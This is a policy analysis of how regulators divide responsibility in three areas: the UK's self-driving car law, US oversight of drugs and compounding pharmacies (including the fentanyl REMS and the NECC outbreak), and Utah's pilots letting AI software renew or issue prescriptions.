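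The "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who can take control while the car drives itself. This person is immune from offences arising from how the car drives. *The Law Commission publishes AV report* (McCormick, 2022) gives dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light as examples. The user must still hold a licence, stay sober and awake, and remain in the driving seat. They are also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it there. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car asks them to take over, but may not use a phone.

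Some cars will have no user-in-charge, so everyone inside will be a passenger. A licensed operator must then oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in trouble. Using a car this way without an authorised system and a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

One company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator, as Waymo might choose to be. If they are separate companies, the Act holds the self-driving entity responsible for a traffic violation unless the operator's breach of its licensing requirements wholly caused it, in which case the minister may not fine the self-driving entity. If both companies contributed, the self-driving entity is still responsible.

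### Authorising a car

A new model of self-driving car needs two approvals, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), a government body, will handle both. For type approval, the VCA checks the vehicle against technical standards before it goes on sale, a step that the American system lacks. For authorisation, it assesses whether the car can drive itself "safely and legally", which the Act defines as driving to an acceptable standard of safety and with an acceptably low risk of traffic violations.

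An authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. The VCA could, for example, authorise a system only for motorways in dry weather. The authorisation therefore covers both the software and the roads, which different regulators oversaw in Waymo's case. The minister can vary the authorisation.

The minister must judge safety by a published statement of principles. The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Law Commissions had consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, and the Commissions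 recommended leaving the choice to the minister.

The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars must at least match careful and competent drivers, and sets out ten draft principles. Cars should, for example, obey traffic law and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond to hazards, interact safely with emergency services and stay within the limits of their design. To assess this behaviour, the VCA has worked with the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, to adapt the framework examiners use for learners.

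### Supervision on the road

The DVSA and the VCA are also likely to share the job of "in-use regulator", watching the cars after authorisation. The Act allows the minister to require companies to collect and share data, and to require the police and local authorities to report incidents directly, whereas California's notices of noncompliance go through the company. If a company breaks the rules or its car commits a traffic violation, the regulator will have several sanctions:

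- A compliance notice orders the company to take steps that make a repeat less likely.
- A redress notice orders it to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users.
- A monetary penalty can grow daily while a company continues to break a requirement. The government has not settled the maximum, and is considering a fixed sum, a share of turnover, or whichever is higher.
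- The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can suspend it on suspicion while making inquiries.

A single violation is legally enough for a suspension, but the Department for Transport intends to start with advice and warnings and to act in proportion to the risk.

A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or fails to provide information the rules require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Companies may also have to nominate a person responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, so does that person, unless they can show that they took all reasonable care.

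Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find the cause, without assigning blame, as Britain's air, rail and marine investigators do. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one the police suspect of a crime. Their recommendations, like those of the American NTSB, will not be binding.

### A red light before and after the handover

Suppose a car with a user-in-charge is driving itself where its authorisation allows and runs a red light. The Act treats this as a traffic infraction by the vehicle, because a person in control would have committed an offence. The user has not committed an offence, but if prosecuted, they must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The car's record of when the system was on should settle that question. The regulator can then ask the self-driving entity for an explanation, order it to correct the software or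 fine it. If the car hit someone, the insurer pays first.

The car then issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a timed request to take over. The user takes the wheel and, a minute later, drives through another red light. The user is now an ordinary driver, and the police can prosecute. The user keeps the immunity after a handover only if the offence results from something the car did earlier and careful, competent driving could not have prevented it. That would help a user who got control at speed a few metres before the junction, but rarely one who had a minute to slow down.

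If the user sleeps through the demand, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, even though nobody has taken the wheel. If the car then runs the light with its system still on, the user may face prosecution and the self-driving entity may face sanctions. But the user keeps the immunity if the car failed to meet the requirement to deal safely with someone who does not respond. Once the user produces enough evidence of that failure, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

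### What is in force in late 2026

Most of the Act's scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle.

| Part of the scheme | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permits for passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, except for civil penalties |
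| Safety principles | Draft; consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
| Authorisation procedure | Consultation on the details still to come |
| Operator licensing, handovers, in-use regulation and penalty limits | Call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026; detailed rules still to come |
| Full operation | Due in 2027 |

The start date for permits comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, and the 2027 target comes from Carrilho on the website Net Zero Compare. A permit exempts a service from ordinary taxi, minicab and bus law, and can cover trials with a safety driver. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

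That consent gives local government a say over use. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for granting consent, including congestion, accessibility and road danger. The national authorities will also judge safety, so London could refuse a service whose cars the minister had found safe enough.

Wayve and Uber have launched a taxi service in London, but *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) describes it as supervised. The service therefore does not test the Act's central roles, which are for cars that nobody is monitoring.

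### Objections and replies

Members of the public at government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that the phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving. That is a reasonable answer for familiar mistakes, such as running a red light, but it is less helpful when software makes a mistake no careful person would make or avoids one that everyone makes.

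Others consider the standard too low for machines that do not drink or get tired. The government replies that the standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes drunk and distracted people, and that nobody has defined a higher one that regulators could measure. The government also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the industry body ITS UK, supports the draft principles.

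Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejects this in its consultation because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. The same shortage of data will make it hard for the minister to show, in the annual report the Act requires, whether the cars are meeting the standard. For now the government is assuming that cars that behave like careful drivers in tests will also make the roads safer.

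When the car hands back control, someone who has been watching a film needs time to understand the road before they can fairly be held responsible for driving. The Act requires the warning to be noticeable, including to disabled users, and the car to keep driving safely until the handover. It also requires the time allowed to be long enough, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. An existing UN rule for automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, while the draft UN regulation leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. The draft safety principles leave handovers to other rules, and the government was still asking in its call for evidence how well people resume control.

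The user's defence against prosecution also depends on data that a company may hold, and insurers need the same data. The Law Commissions recommended recording when the system switches on or off, issues a handover request or detects a collision. They also recommended a duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly.

The regulator also depends on companies. The Department for Transport accepts that safety assurance "will rely on information provided by" the self-driving entities. The criminal offences, police reports and powers to search premises are the main protection against concealment. They should deter lying, but they help less when a company has failed to notice a fault, which a regulator without its own engineers could also miss.

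Giving one minister so much authority reduces the risk that two regulators will each leave a harm to the other, but it also means that if the VCA authorises an unsafe car, the same agency may help decide whether to suspend the authorisation. The no-blame inspectors could expose the error, but they will be civil servants appointed by the same minister. The government has promised regulations to protect their independence.

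There is very little operating evidence for any of this. The consultation relies on American data, including a study by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, and acknowledges that other companies' cars, or cars in Britain, may perform differently. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driving seat, so their record cannot show whether people will take over safely when prompted, or whether courts will easily be able to tell who was responsible at the time.

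## Medicines: federal approval, state control of prescribing and pharmacies

American law regulates medicines separately from the people who prescribe and dispense them. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. The states license doctors and pharmacists and can discipline them. Responsibility for cars is divided in much the same way, except that NHTSA lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while a drug company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

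A company has to test a drug in patients with a particular condition, and the FDA approves it for that condition at stated doses. The approved uses go on the drug's label, an official document that also covers side effects and warnings. The FDA controls the label's wording and, as *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* explains, restricts the company's marketing to those uses.

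Doctors do not have to follow the label. The FDA approved trazodone as an antidepressant, for example, but many doctors prescribe it off-label for insomnia. According to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, a doctor may legally prescribe an approved drug to any patient for any use, and the Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing "an accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating drugs without interfering in medicine. A company would still risk prosecution if it advertised trazodone as a sleeping pill.

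State controls on doctors do not depend on the label either. A medical board can suspend a doctor who prescribes carelessly, and an injured patient can sue, whether or not the FDA approved the use.

States have sometimes tried to restrict the drug itself. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, a strong opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved a few months earlier. A federal judge blocked the ban, ruling that it would obstruct the FDA's work of making safe and effective drugs available, and the state then put conditions on how doctors could prescribe the drug. But in 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia restrict mifepristone, an approved abortion drug, under its abortion law. Courts have not settled how far a state may restrict a drug that the FDA has approved.

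### How common off-label prescribing is, and how risky

The standard estimate of off-label prescribing comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a 2001 national survey in which doctors reported the drugs they prescribed and the condition each was for. They compared the reported uses of 160 common drugs with the uses the FDA had approved, then checked the unapproved uses against a reference work that grades the scientific evidence. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label. Of these, 73% had little or no scientific support, or about 15% of all the uses studied. The off-label rate varied widely between drugs and was 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribe for pain.

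More recent figures are similar or higher. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* reports an off-label share of 25% for Americans living outside institutions between 2016 and 2021. Off-label prescribing is much more common for some patients. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates of 50% to 75% for cancer therapies, and a study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. Drug companies have historically left children and pregnant women out of their trials, so doctors who kept to the label would have little to offer them.

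Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) looked directly for harm from off-label prescribing in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*. They followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The doctors used an electronic record that required them to enter the reason for each prescription, which American prescriptions usually omit. The record also showed when they stopped a drug because of an adverse event.

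About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs used off-label and 12.5 on drugs used as approved. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Eguale and colleagues found a 44% higher rate for off-label use. The rate was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong scientific evidence, and about the same as for approved uses when the evidence was strong.

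The Quebec study was observational, and its statistical adjustment may not fully account for doctors choosing off-label drugs for patients who are sicker or for whom the usual treatment has already failed. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a much smaller Italian study, found adverse reactions with 13% of both off-label and on-label prescriptions, although children taking two or more off-label drugs had higher odds of a reaction. Still, the contrast between well-supported and poorly supported uses in Quebec suggests that the evidence for a use matters more than whether the use is on the label.

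No regulator routinely checks the evidence for off-label uses. The FDA normally reviews a new use only if a company applies for it, and a company whose drug already sells well for that use has little reason to pay for trials. State boards judge individual doctors, usually after a complaint. The system relies on doctors to know which off-label uses have good evidence, and the 73% figure suggests that they often prescribe without it.

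### Conditions attached to a drug

Some drugs are too dangerous to leave to that judgement alone. In 2007 Congress authorised the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013, *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*). The manufacturer must run this programme as a condition of selling the drug. A REMS can be as little as a leaflet for patients. According to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, 63 drugs or classes of drug had a REMS in May 2023, and 59 of these included stronger measures such as patient registries, compulsory blood tests, or training and certification for doctors and pharmacies.

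The acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, has one of the strictest programmes. The doctor and the pharmacy must both enrol. A patient who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests, and the pharmacist checks a central system before handing over each month's supply.

The FDA does not license doctors or pharmacists, so it regulates them through the manufacturer. It can require the company to supply only certified pharmacies, which must refuse prescriptions from doctors who have not enrolled. A product regulator can therefore control some uses of a product without taking over the licensing of its users.

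These programmes can also keep drugs from people who need them. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has resisted other drugs, but it can dangerously lower the number of white blood cells. For years a patient could get it only if the results of regular blood tests were reported to the programme. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary and made the drug harder to get.

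Evidence on whether REMS programmes prevent harm is mixed. In 2013 the health department's inspector general doubted their effectiveness, partly because the FDA lacked the data to judge it.

### The fentanyl programme

Fast-acting fentanyl products are a hard test of the method. These lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver a very strong opioid through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and so have built up a tolerance. A single dose can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance.

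A shared REMS for these products began in 2012. Doctors and pharmacies had to enrol. Doctors also had to read training material and pass a test, and they signed an agreement with each patient.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined the programme's results in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (JAMA, 2019), using 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents included the manufacturers' yearly assessments of the programme. Analyses of insurance claims in those documents indicated that between about 35% and 55% of patients were not opioid-tolerant and should never have received the products. Even the lower figure is very high for the error the programme most needed to prevent, though some of these patients may have been tolerant, because claims data can miss drugs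 that patients paid for in cash.

The programme certified that doctors had passed a test but did not check whether their patients were opioid-tolerant. It also relied on manufacturers to run it and report on it, although they earned money from every prescription. One of them, Insys, was bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray during these years, and in 2019 a federal jury convicted its founder and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy.

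The FDA had the yearly reports all along, so a lack of information did not cause this failure. In December 2020 it finally changed the rules for outpatients. Doctors must now document the patient's tolerance with each prescription, and pharmacies must verify it before dispensing the drug. The check now happens at the moment of use, as in the isotretinoin programme.

### The New England Compounding Center

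A REMS works only if the drug reaches patients through a company that the FDA regulates, but compounding pharmacies make drugs themselves. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) gives the example of a pharmacist who grinds up a tablet and puts it in a cherry-flavoured liquid for a child. The FDA does not review the result, because an approval process for one child's medicine would be impractical. States have traditionally supervised this work as part of pharmacy practice.

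The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, had a pharmacy licence but worked on a much larger scale. Between May and August 2012 it made three lots, more than 17,000 doses in total, of a steroid that doctors inject near the spine for back pain. The lots were contaminated with a fungus, and about 14,000 people may have received injections from them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, eventually counted 753 infections in 20 states and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors later put the deaths at more than 100.

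NECC's regulators had known about its problems for a decade. The main events below come from *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012*, a 2012 report by staff of the Senate health committee (HELP).

| Date | What regulators learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NECC was sending doctors blank prescription forms, which state law forbade | The Massachusetts pharmacy board sent a private warning |
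| March–April 2002 | Up to five patients fell ill after steroid injections | The FDA inspected, joined for part of the time by the board, and found missing records and poor sterilisation procedures |
| August 2002–February 2003 | At least two patients had meningitis-like symptoms, and 5 of 16 vials of the suspected steroid contained bacteria | The FDA referred NECC to the board |
| 2004 | Inspectors for the board found the earlier safety faults corrected | The board proposed a public reprimand and three years' probation, which NECC refused |
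| January 2006 | An outside auditor found gloves with holes and no hand-washing rule | The board had already agreed to a non-public settlement, and closed the case in June |
| July 2012 | Colorado sent photographs showing that NECC was shipping drugs without prescriptions for named patients | The board's executive director did not act |

The steroid suspected in August 2002 was the same drug that caused the outbreak ten years later.

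The FDA and the board made the decisive choice at a meeting on 5 February 2003, when they settled on treating NECC as a compounder rather than a manufacturer. As a manufacturer, it would have needed FDA approval for its drugs and had to meet federal production standards. The FDA's representative warned of "potential for serious public health consequences" if the company did not improve, but said the agency would generally defer to the state. The FDA's inspection report went further, recommending that the state stop NECC from producing drugs until it could do so reliably, and that the FDA seek a court order if the state was unwilling. The board took no clear action for a year, and the committee's staff found no sign that the FDA had checked.

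The FDA had some reason to hesitate. Section 503A, added to the federal drug statute in 1997, set out when a compounded drug is exempt from FDA approval and restricted advertising by compounders. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the advertising restrictions as a violation of free speech, but it did not decide whether the rest of the section was still valid. One federal appeals court had held that the rest was invalid too, and in 2008 another held that it was valid, so the FDA's powers varied by region. Fox News reported that House Republicans had found that the agency suspended inspections of compounding pharmacies in 2011 on its lawyers' advice.

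But the Senate staff point out that nobody disputed the FDA's general power over adulterated and unapproved drugs, which would seem to include vials containing bacteria. The FDA sent NECC a warning letter about other products in December 2006 but did not inspect the company again until the outbreak.

The board had the clearer power, since NECC needed a licence from it to operate. Massachusetts also required each dose to have a prescription for a named patient. NECC had been breaking that rule for years, so the board could have acted without judging the company's sterile technique. Instead it sent private letters. It had no reliable system for logging complaints, and the head of NECC served on a state committee that was revising the rules for compounders. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the state fired the board's director and its counsel in November 2012 over the Colorado complaint.

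The Associated Press' *Report Finds Lax Oversight of Specialty Pharmacies* (2013) describes a report by House Democrats, which found that pharmacy boards in nearly all states lacked the information and expertise to oversee companies like NECC, and that most did not routinely inspect them. State borders also limited enforcement. NECC could ship to at least 45 states. In 2011 Colorado ordered it to stop shipping there without prescriptions, but the state could not close a factory in Massachusetts.

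The FDA knew how to judge a sterile drug factory but doubted its authority over NECC, and the board, which had that authority, lacked the expertise. This left a gap in practice, although either regulator could probably have prevented the outbreak with its existing powers. Classifying NECC as a pharmacy also led them to overlook the risk of making thousands of injections at once. There had been earlier warnings, too. Senator Markey's office counted at least 23 other deaths linked to compounding pharmacies over the previous decade.

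### The 2013 Act

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. The Act removed the unconstitutional advertising rules from section 503A, which ended the doubt about the rest of the section. It also added section 503B, which created a new kind of larger-scale compounder called an "outsourcing facility". Drugs from both kinds of compounder are exempt from FDA approval, but on different conditions.

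| | 503A pharmacy | 503B outsourcing facility | Conventional manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | State board | FDA | FDA |
| FDA approval for each new drug | No | No | Yes |
| Prescription for a named patient | Required | Not required for supplies to clinics and hospitals | Not required for supplies to clinics and hospitals |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Exempt | Apply | Apply |
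| FDA inspections | No regular schedule | Scheduled by risk | Scheduled by risk |
| Reports of adverse events to the FDA | Not required | Required | Required |

The Act put large-scale compounding under federal supervision without requiring full approval for every drug. A hospital can buy ready-filled syringes from a facility the FDA inspects. If a 503A pharmacy sells without prescriptions, as NECC did, it loses its exemption, and the FDA can act against its products as unapproved drugs.

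Registration is voluntary, however. A letter from the FDA (2019) to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, quotes the legal definition of an outsourcing facility as one that "has elected to register". A pharmacy can grow very large and remain under its state board, as long as it has a prescription for each patient. The Act moved the boundary away from the vague question of who is a manufacturer, but it set no size at which federal supervision becomes compulsory.

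Section 503A does limit interstate sales. A pharmacy may send no more than 5% of its prescriptions out of state unless its home state has signed an agreement with the FDA to investigate complaints and watch for excessive shipments. The FDA published a standard agreement in 2020, but a federal court sent it back for further analysis the next year, and the agency said it would not enforce the limit in the meantime. Eight years after the Act, the provision aimed at companies like NECC was therefore still not being enforced.

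### Compounded weight-loss drugs

GLP-1s, which are drugs that treat diabetes and obesity, put the new boundary under pressure. The best known are semaglutide, sold by Novo Nordisk as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, sold by Eli Lilly as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both went on the FDA's shortage list in 2022. Compounders ordinarily may not make what is essentially a copy of an approved drug, though 503A pharmacies may do so in small amounts. When a drug is in shortage, both kinds of compounder may copy it. Telehealth companies, which connect patients with doctors online, built a large business on the shortage exception.

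The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in late 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and gave compounders a few months to stop. Many patients stayed on compounded versions. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) cited a 2024 survey in which close to a third of Americans on a GLP-1 got it from a compounder. *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026), published the same month, put the share at nearly one in five. These figures may not be strictly comparable, but they show that the market continued after the end of the shortage that had made it lawful.

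Price is the main reason. Without insurance or discounts, the approved drugs can cost more than $1,000 a month, Quartz reported, and patents will probably keep generic semaglutide out of the United States until 2032. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, reports compounders' argument that they widen access, lower prices and serve patients who need a version made for them.

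The law recognises only the last of these reasons. Under section 503A, a drug does not count as a copy if the pharmacy changed it for a particular patient and the prescribing doctor determined that the change makes a significant difference for that patient. Some pharmacies began adding vitamins to the drugs. The FDA's authority over the product then depended on the medical judgement of a doctor whom only the states supervise.

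The FDA challenged this in a warning letter to Empower on 18 September 2026. It objected to copies in "inordinate amounts" (CBS News, *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*). *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news item based on a law firm's analysis, describes the FDA's reasoning. Some prescriptions had no statement of a significant difference, while others repeated the same statement for large numbers of patients. The FDA held that adding vitamin B12 or a similar ingredient does not by itself show such a difference, and it pointed to the pharmacy's huge output as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext. It also questioned the preset menus on telehealth platforms. Even if a contract tells doctors to use their own judgement, software that steers them to a predetermined choice may mean nobody has really considered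 the patient.

The letter is not a court ruling. The FDA (2017) had already told the same company that some of its products failed to meet the conditions of section 503A.

Telehealth companies are harder to fit into this division, since many neither make the drug nor formally prescribe it. The FDA has pursued them mainly over their advertising, announcing 30 warning letters in March 2026 and 25 more in June. Some companies in the June group had claimed that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). The agency also needs help from the states, which can discipline the doctors who work for these companies. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *FDA warns about "third-party" sellers* reports that the FDA has written to the Federation of State Medical Boards to explain its campaign.

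Some compounders have had serious lapses in quality. In January 2026 the FDA told Boothwyn Pharmacy that it had distributed compounded tirzepatide that failed a sterility test. In April the FDA wrote to ProRx, a registered outsourcing facility, describing serious deficiencies in sterile production and noting that the company had recalled tirzepatide and semaglutide in October 2025. Federal supervision brought inspectors to the ProRx factory but had not prevented the problem. Another compounder recalled tirzepatide in October 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound*). These cases prove that the danger is real, but they cannot show how often compounded drugs are faulty, because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble.

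The FDA is also narrowing the rules for outsourcing facilities, which may make a drug from bulk ingredients only if the drug is in shortage or the ingredient is on a list of those for which there is a clinical need. The FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) proposed in May to leave semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide off that list. The agency reasoned that nothing about the approved versions makes them medically unsuitable for some patients in a way that compounding would fix. It does not count a lower price as a clinical need, because almost any patented drug would then qualify and companies would have less reason to seek approval.

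The list binds only outsourcing facilities, which have to meet federal manufacturing standards. A 503A pharmacy does not have to meet them, and could go on making the drugs for any patient whose doctor recorded a significant difference. Unless the FDA can enforce that condition, the proposal may push production towards these less closely supervised compounders. *A "New Era" of Consumer Medicine?*, a law firm article on JD Supra, doubts that sections 503A and 503B are sufficient for the agency's aims, but expects little from Congress, which has other priorities.

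Meanwhile the health department, which includes the FDA, has loosened the rules for other drugs. In October 2026 HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) announced that the department would not act against state-licensed pharmacies or doctors for compounding certain peptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Lupkin (2026), in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*, counts six of them, none approved by the FDA. The department cited public interest in the peptides and the lack of approved alternatives, and reserved the right to change course if a safety problem appeared. Supervising the quality of these drugs falls mostly to the state boards, as it did with NECC.

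### Compounders and companies that modify AI models

A deployer that fine-tunes a model or rewrites its instructions is in some ways like a compounder. Both alter a product after its maker has finished testing it, and both may have good reasons, because a general product does not suit everyone. Regulators also face a similar difficulty with both, because a hospital that adjusts a model for its own patients looks like a user, while a company that sells one adapted version to hundreds of hospitals looks more like a manufacturer.

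The FDA already draws such a line for some medical software. Thompson and Snyder cite its 2011 rule on systems that store and transfer data from medical devices, under which a user who modifies the system beyond the maker's specifications becomes a manufacturer. They also note that state medical boards are not set up to review software. A hospital whose engineers modify software could therefore be in NECC's position, overseen by a state regulator that has authority over the institution but little ability to judge what it makes.

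Scale is harder to see with software. A pharmacy that grows from ten patients to ten thousand needs more staff, clean rooms and deliveries, and the FDA could use Empower's output as evidence against it. A company can offer the same modified chatbot to a million people without any such visible change. A rule based on volume would therefore need usage reports from either the company or the developer whose model it runs.

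An AI developer is often better placed to help than a drug company. Novo Nordisk does not supply the semaglutide that compounders use and cannot stop them from mixing it badly. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off their access. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then modify a copy without the developer's knowledge.

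Compounding law also relies on comparison with an approved drug. The FDA can judge whether a compounded injection is essentially a copy, or whether a change makes a significant difference to a patient, because it has already reviewed the original for a stated use. Regulators have no such baseline for a general-purpose model. Every compounding pharmacy has a licence that its state can suspend, whereas a start-up that adapts a model for the public may not need one.

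## AI that prescribes in Utah: medical device or medical practice

The FDA's job is easy to distinguish from the states' when the product is a pill and the prescriber is a person. Utah has been testing software that is both product and prescriber. A company built it and can copy it like any other program, but it also decides whether a patient should have a drug, a decision that only licensed people have made until now.

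### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic is a start-up whose chatbot answers health questions and, for a fee, connects patients with doctors. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with two bodies in Utah's commerce department, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing. The state announced the pilot in January 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). The signed terms, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allow the software to renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a prescription that a human clinician has already written. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

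A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription network, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.
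4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Some are riskier, and Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, has pointed to the blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, Smith often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. The state has since removed two drugs, one for headaches and one for irregular heartbeat.

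### Nolla's new prescriptions

A pilot from Nolla Health, which Utah had approved by 5 October 2026, goes further because its software diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin.

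In both pilots, physicians review less as the software builds up a record.

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients, under the original terms | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of cases each month |

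The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage. Under the original terms, 250 easy renewals of blood-pressure pills could have qualified Doctronic for blood thinners. Now each group of drugs needs a separate 250 prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In pilots like Nolla's, two physicians must approve each early prescription. To advance, the software must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have stopped. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full physician review.

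### What the early results can show

About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the AI office published an update in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the software and a physician disagreed, Doctronic graded the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that a determined attacker could exploit, though the office judged the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

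A physician was still approving every renewal, so these results provide little evidence of how safe the software would be without that approval. The numbers are also small. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every thousand renewals, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no such mistake in 250 renewals, and about a 29% chance of seeing none in 1,250.

Doctronic's evidence was a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those visits were not prescription renewals, and agreement with a clinician does not prove that a patient did well. The pilot also relies on the company's physicians to check its software, much as the fentanyl programme relied on manufacturers to report on themselves. Utah's AI office says it verifies the main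 figures.

### A waiver of state law

Utah's legislature created the AI office in 2024 and allowed it to grant "regulatory mitigation", which relaxes or suspends a state rule for one company for a limited time. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, which lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. The office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, for a teenage mental-health app and a dental diagnosis tool.

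In Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promised not to pursue the renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. That second promise is hard to reconcile with the AI office's public statement that the licensing standards for the responsible physicians are "untouched".

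The waiver leaves patients free to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insure. Utah's 2024 law, however, shields the state from liability for the pilots, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* notes.

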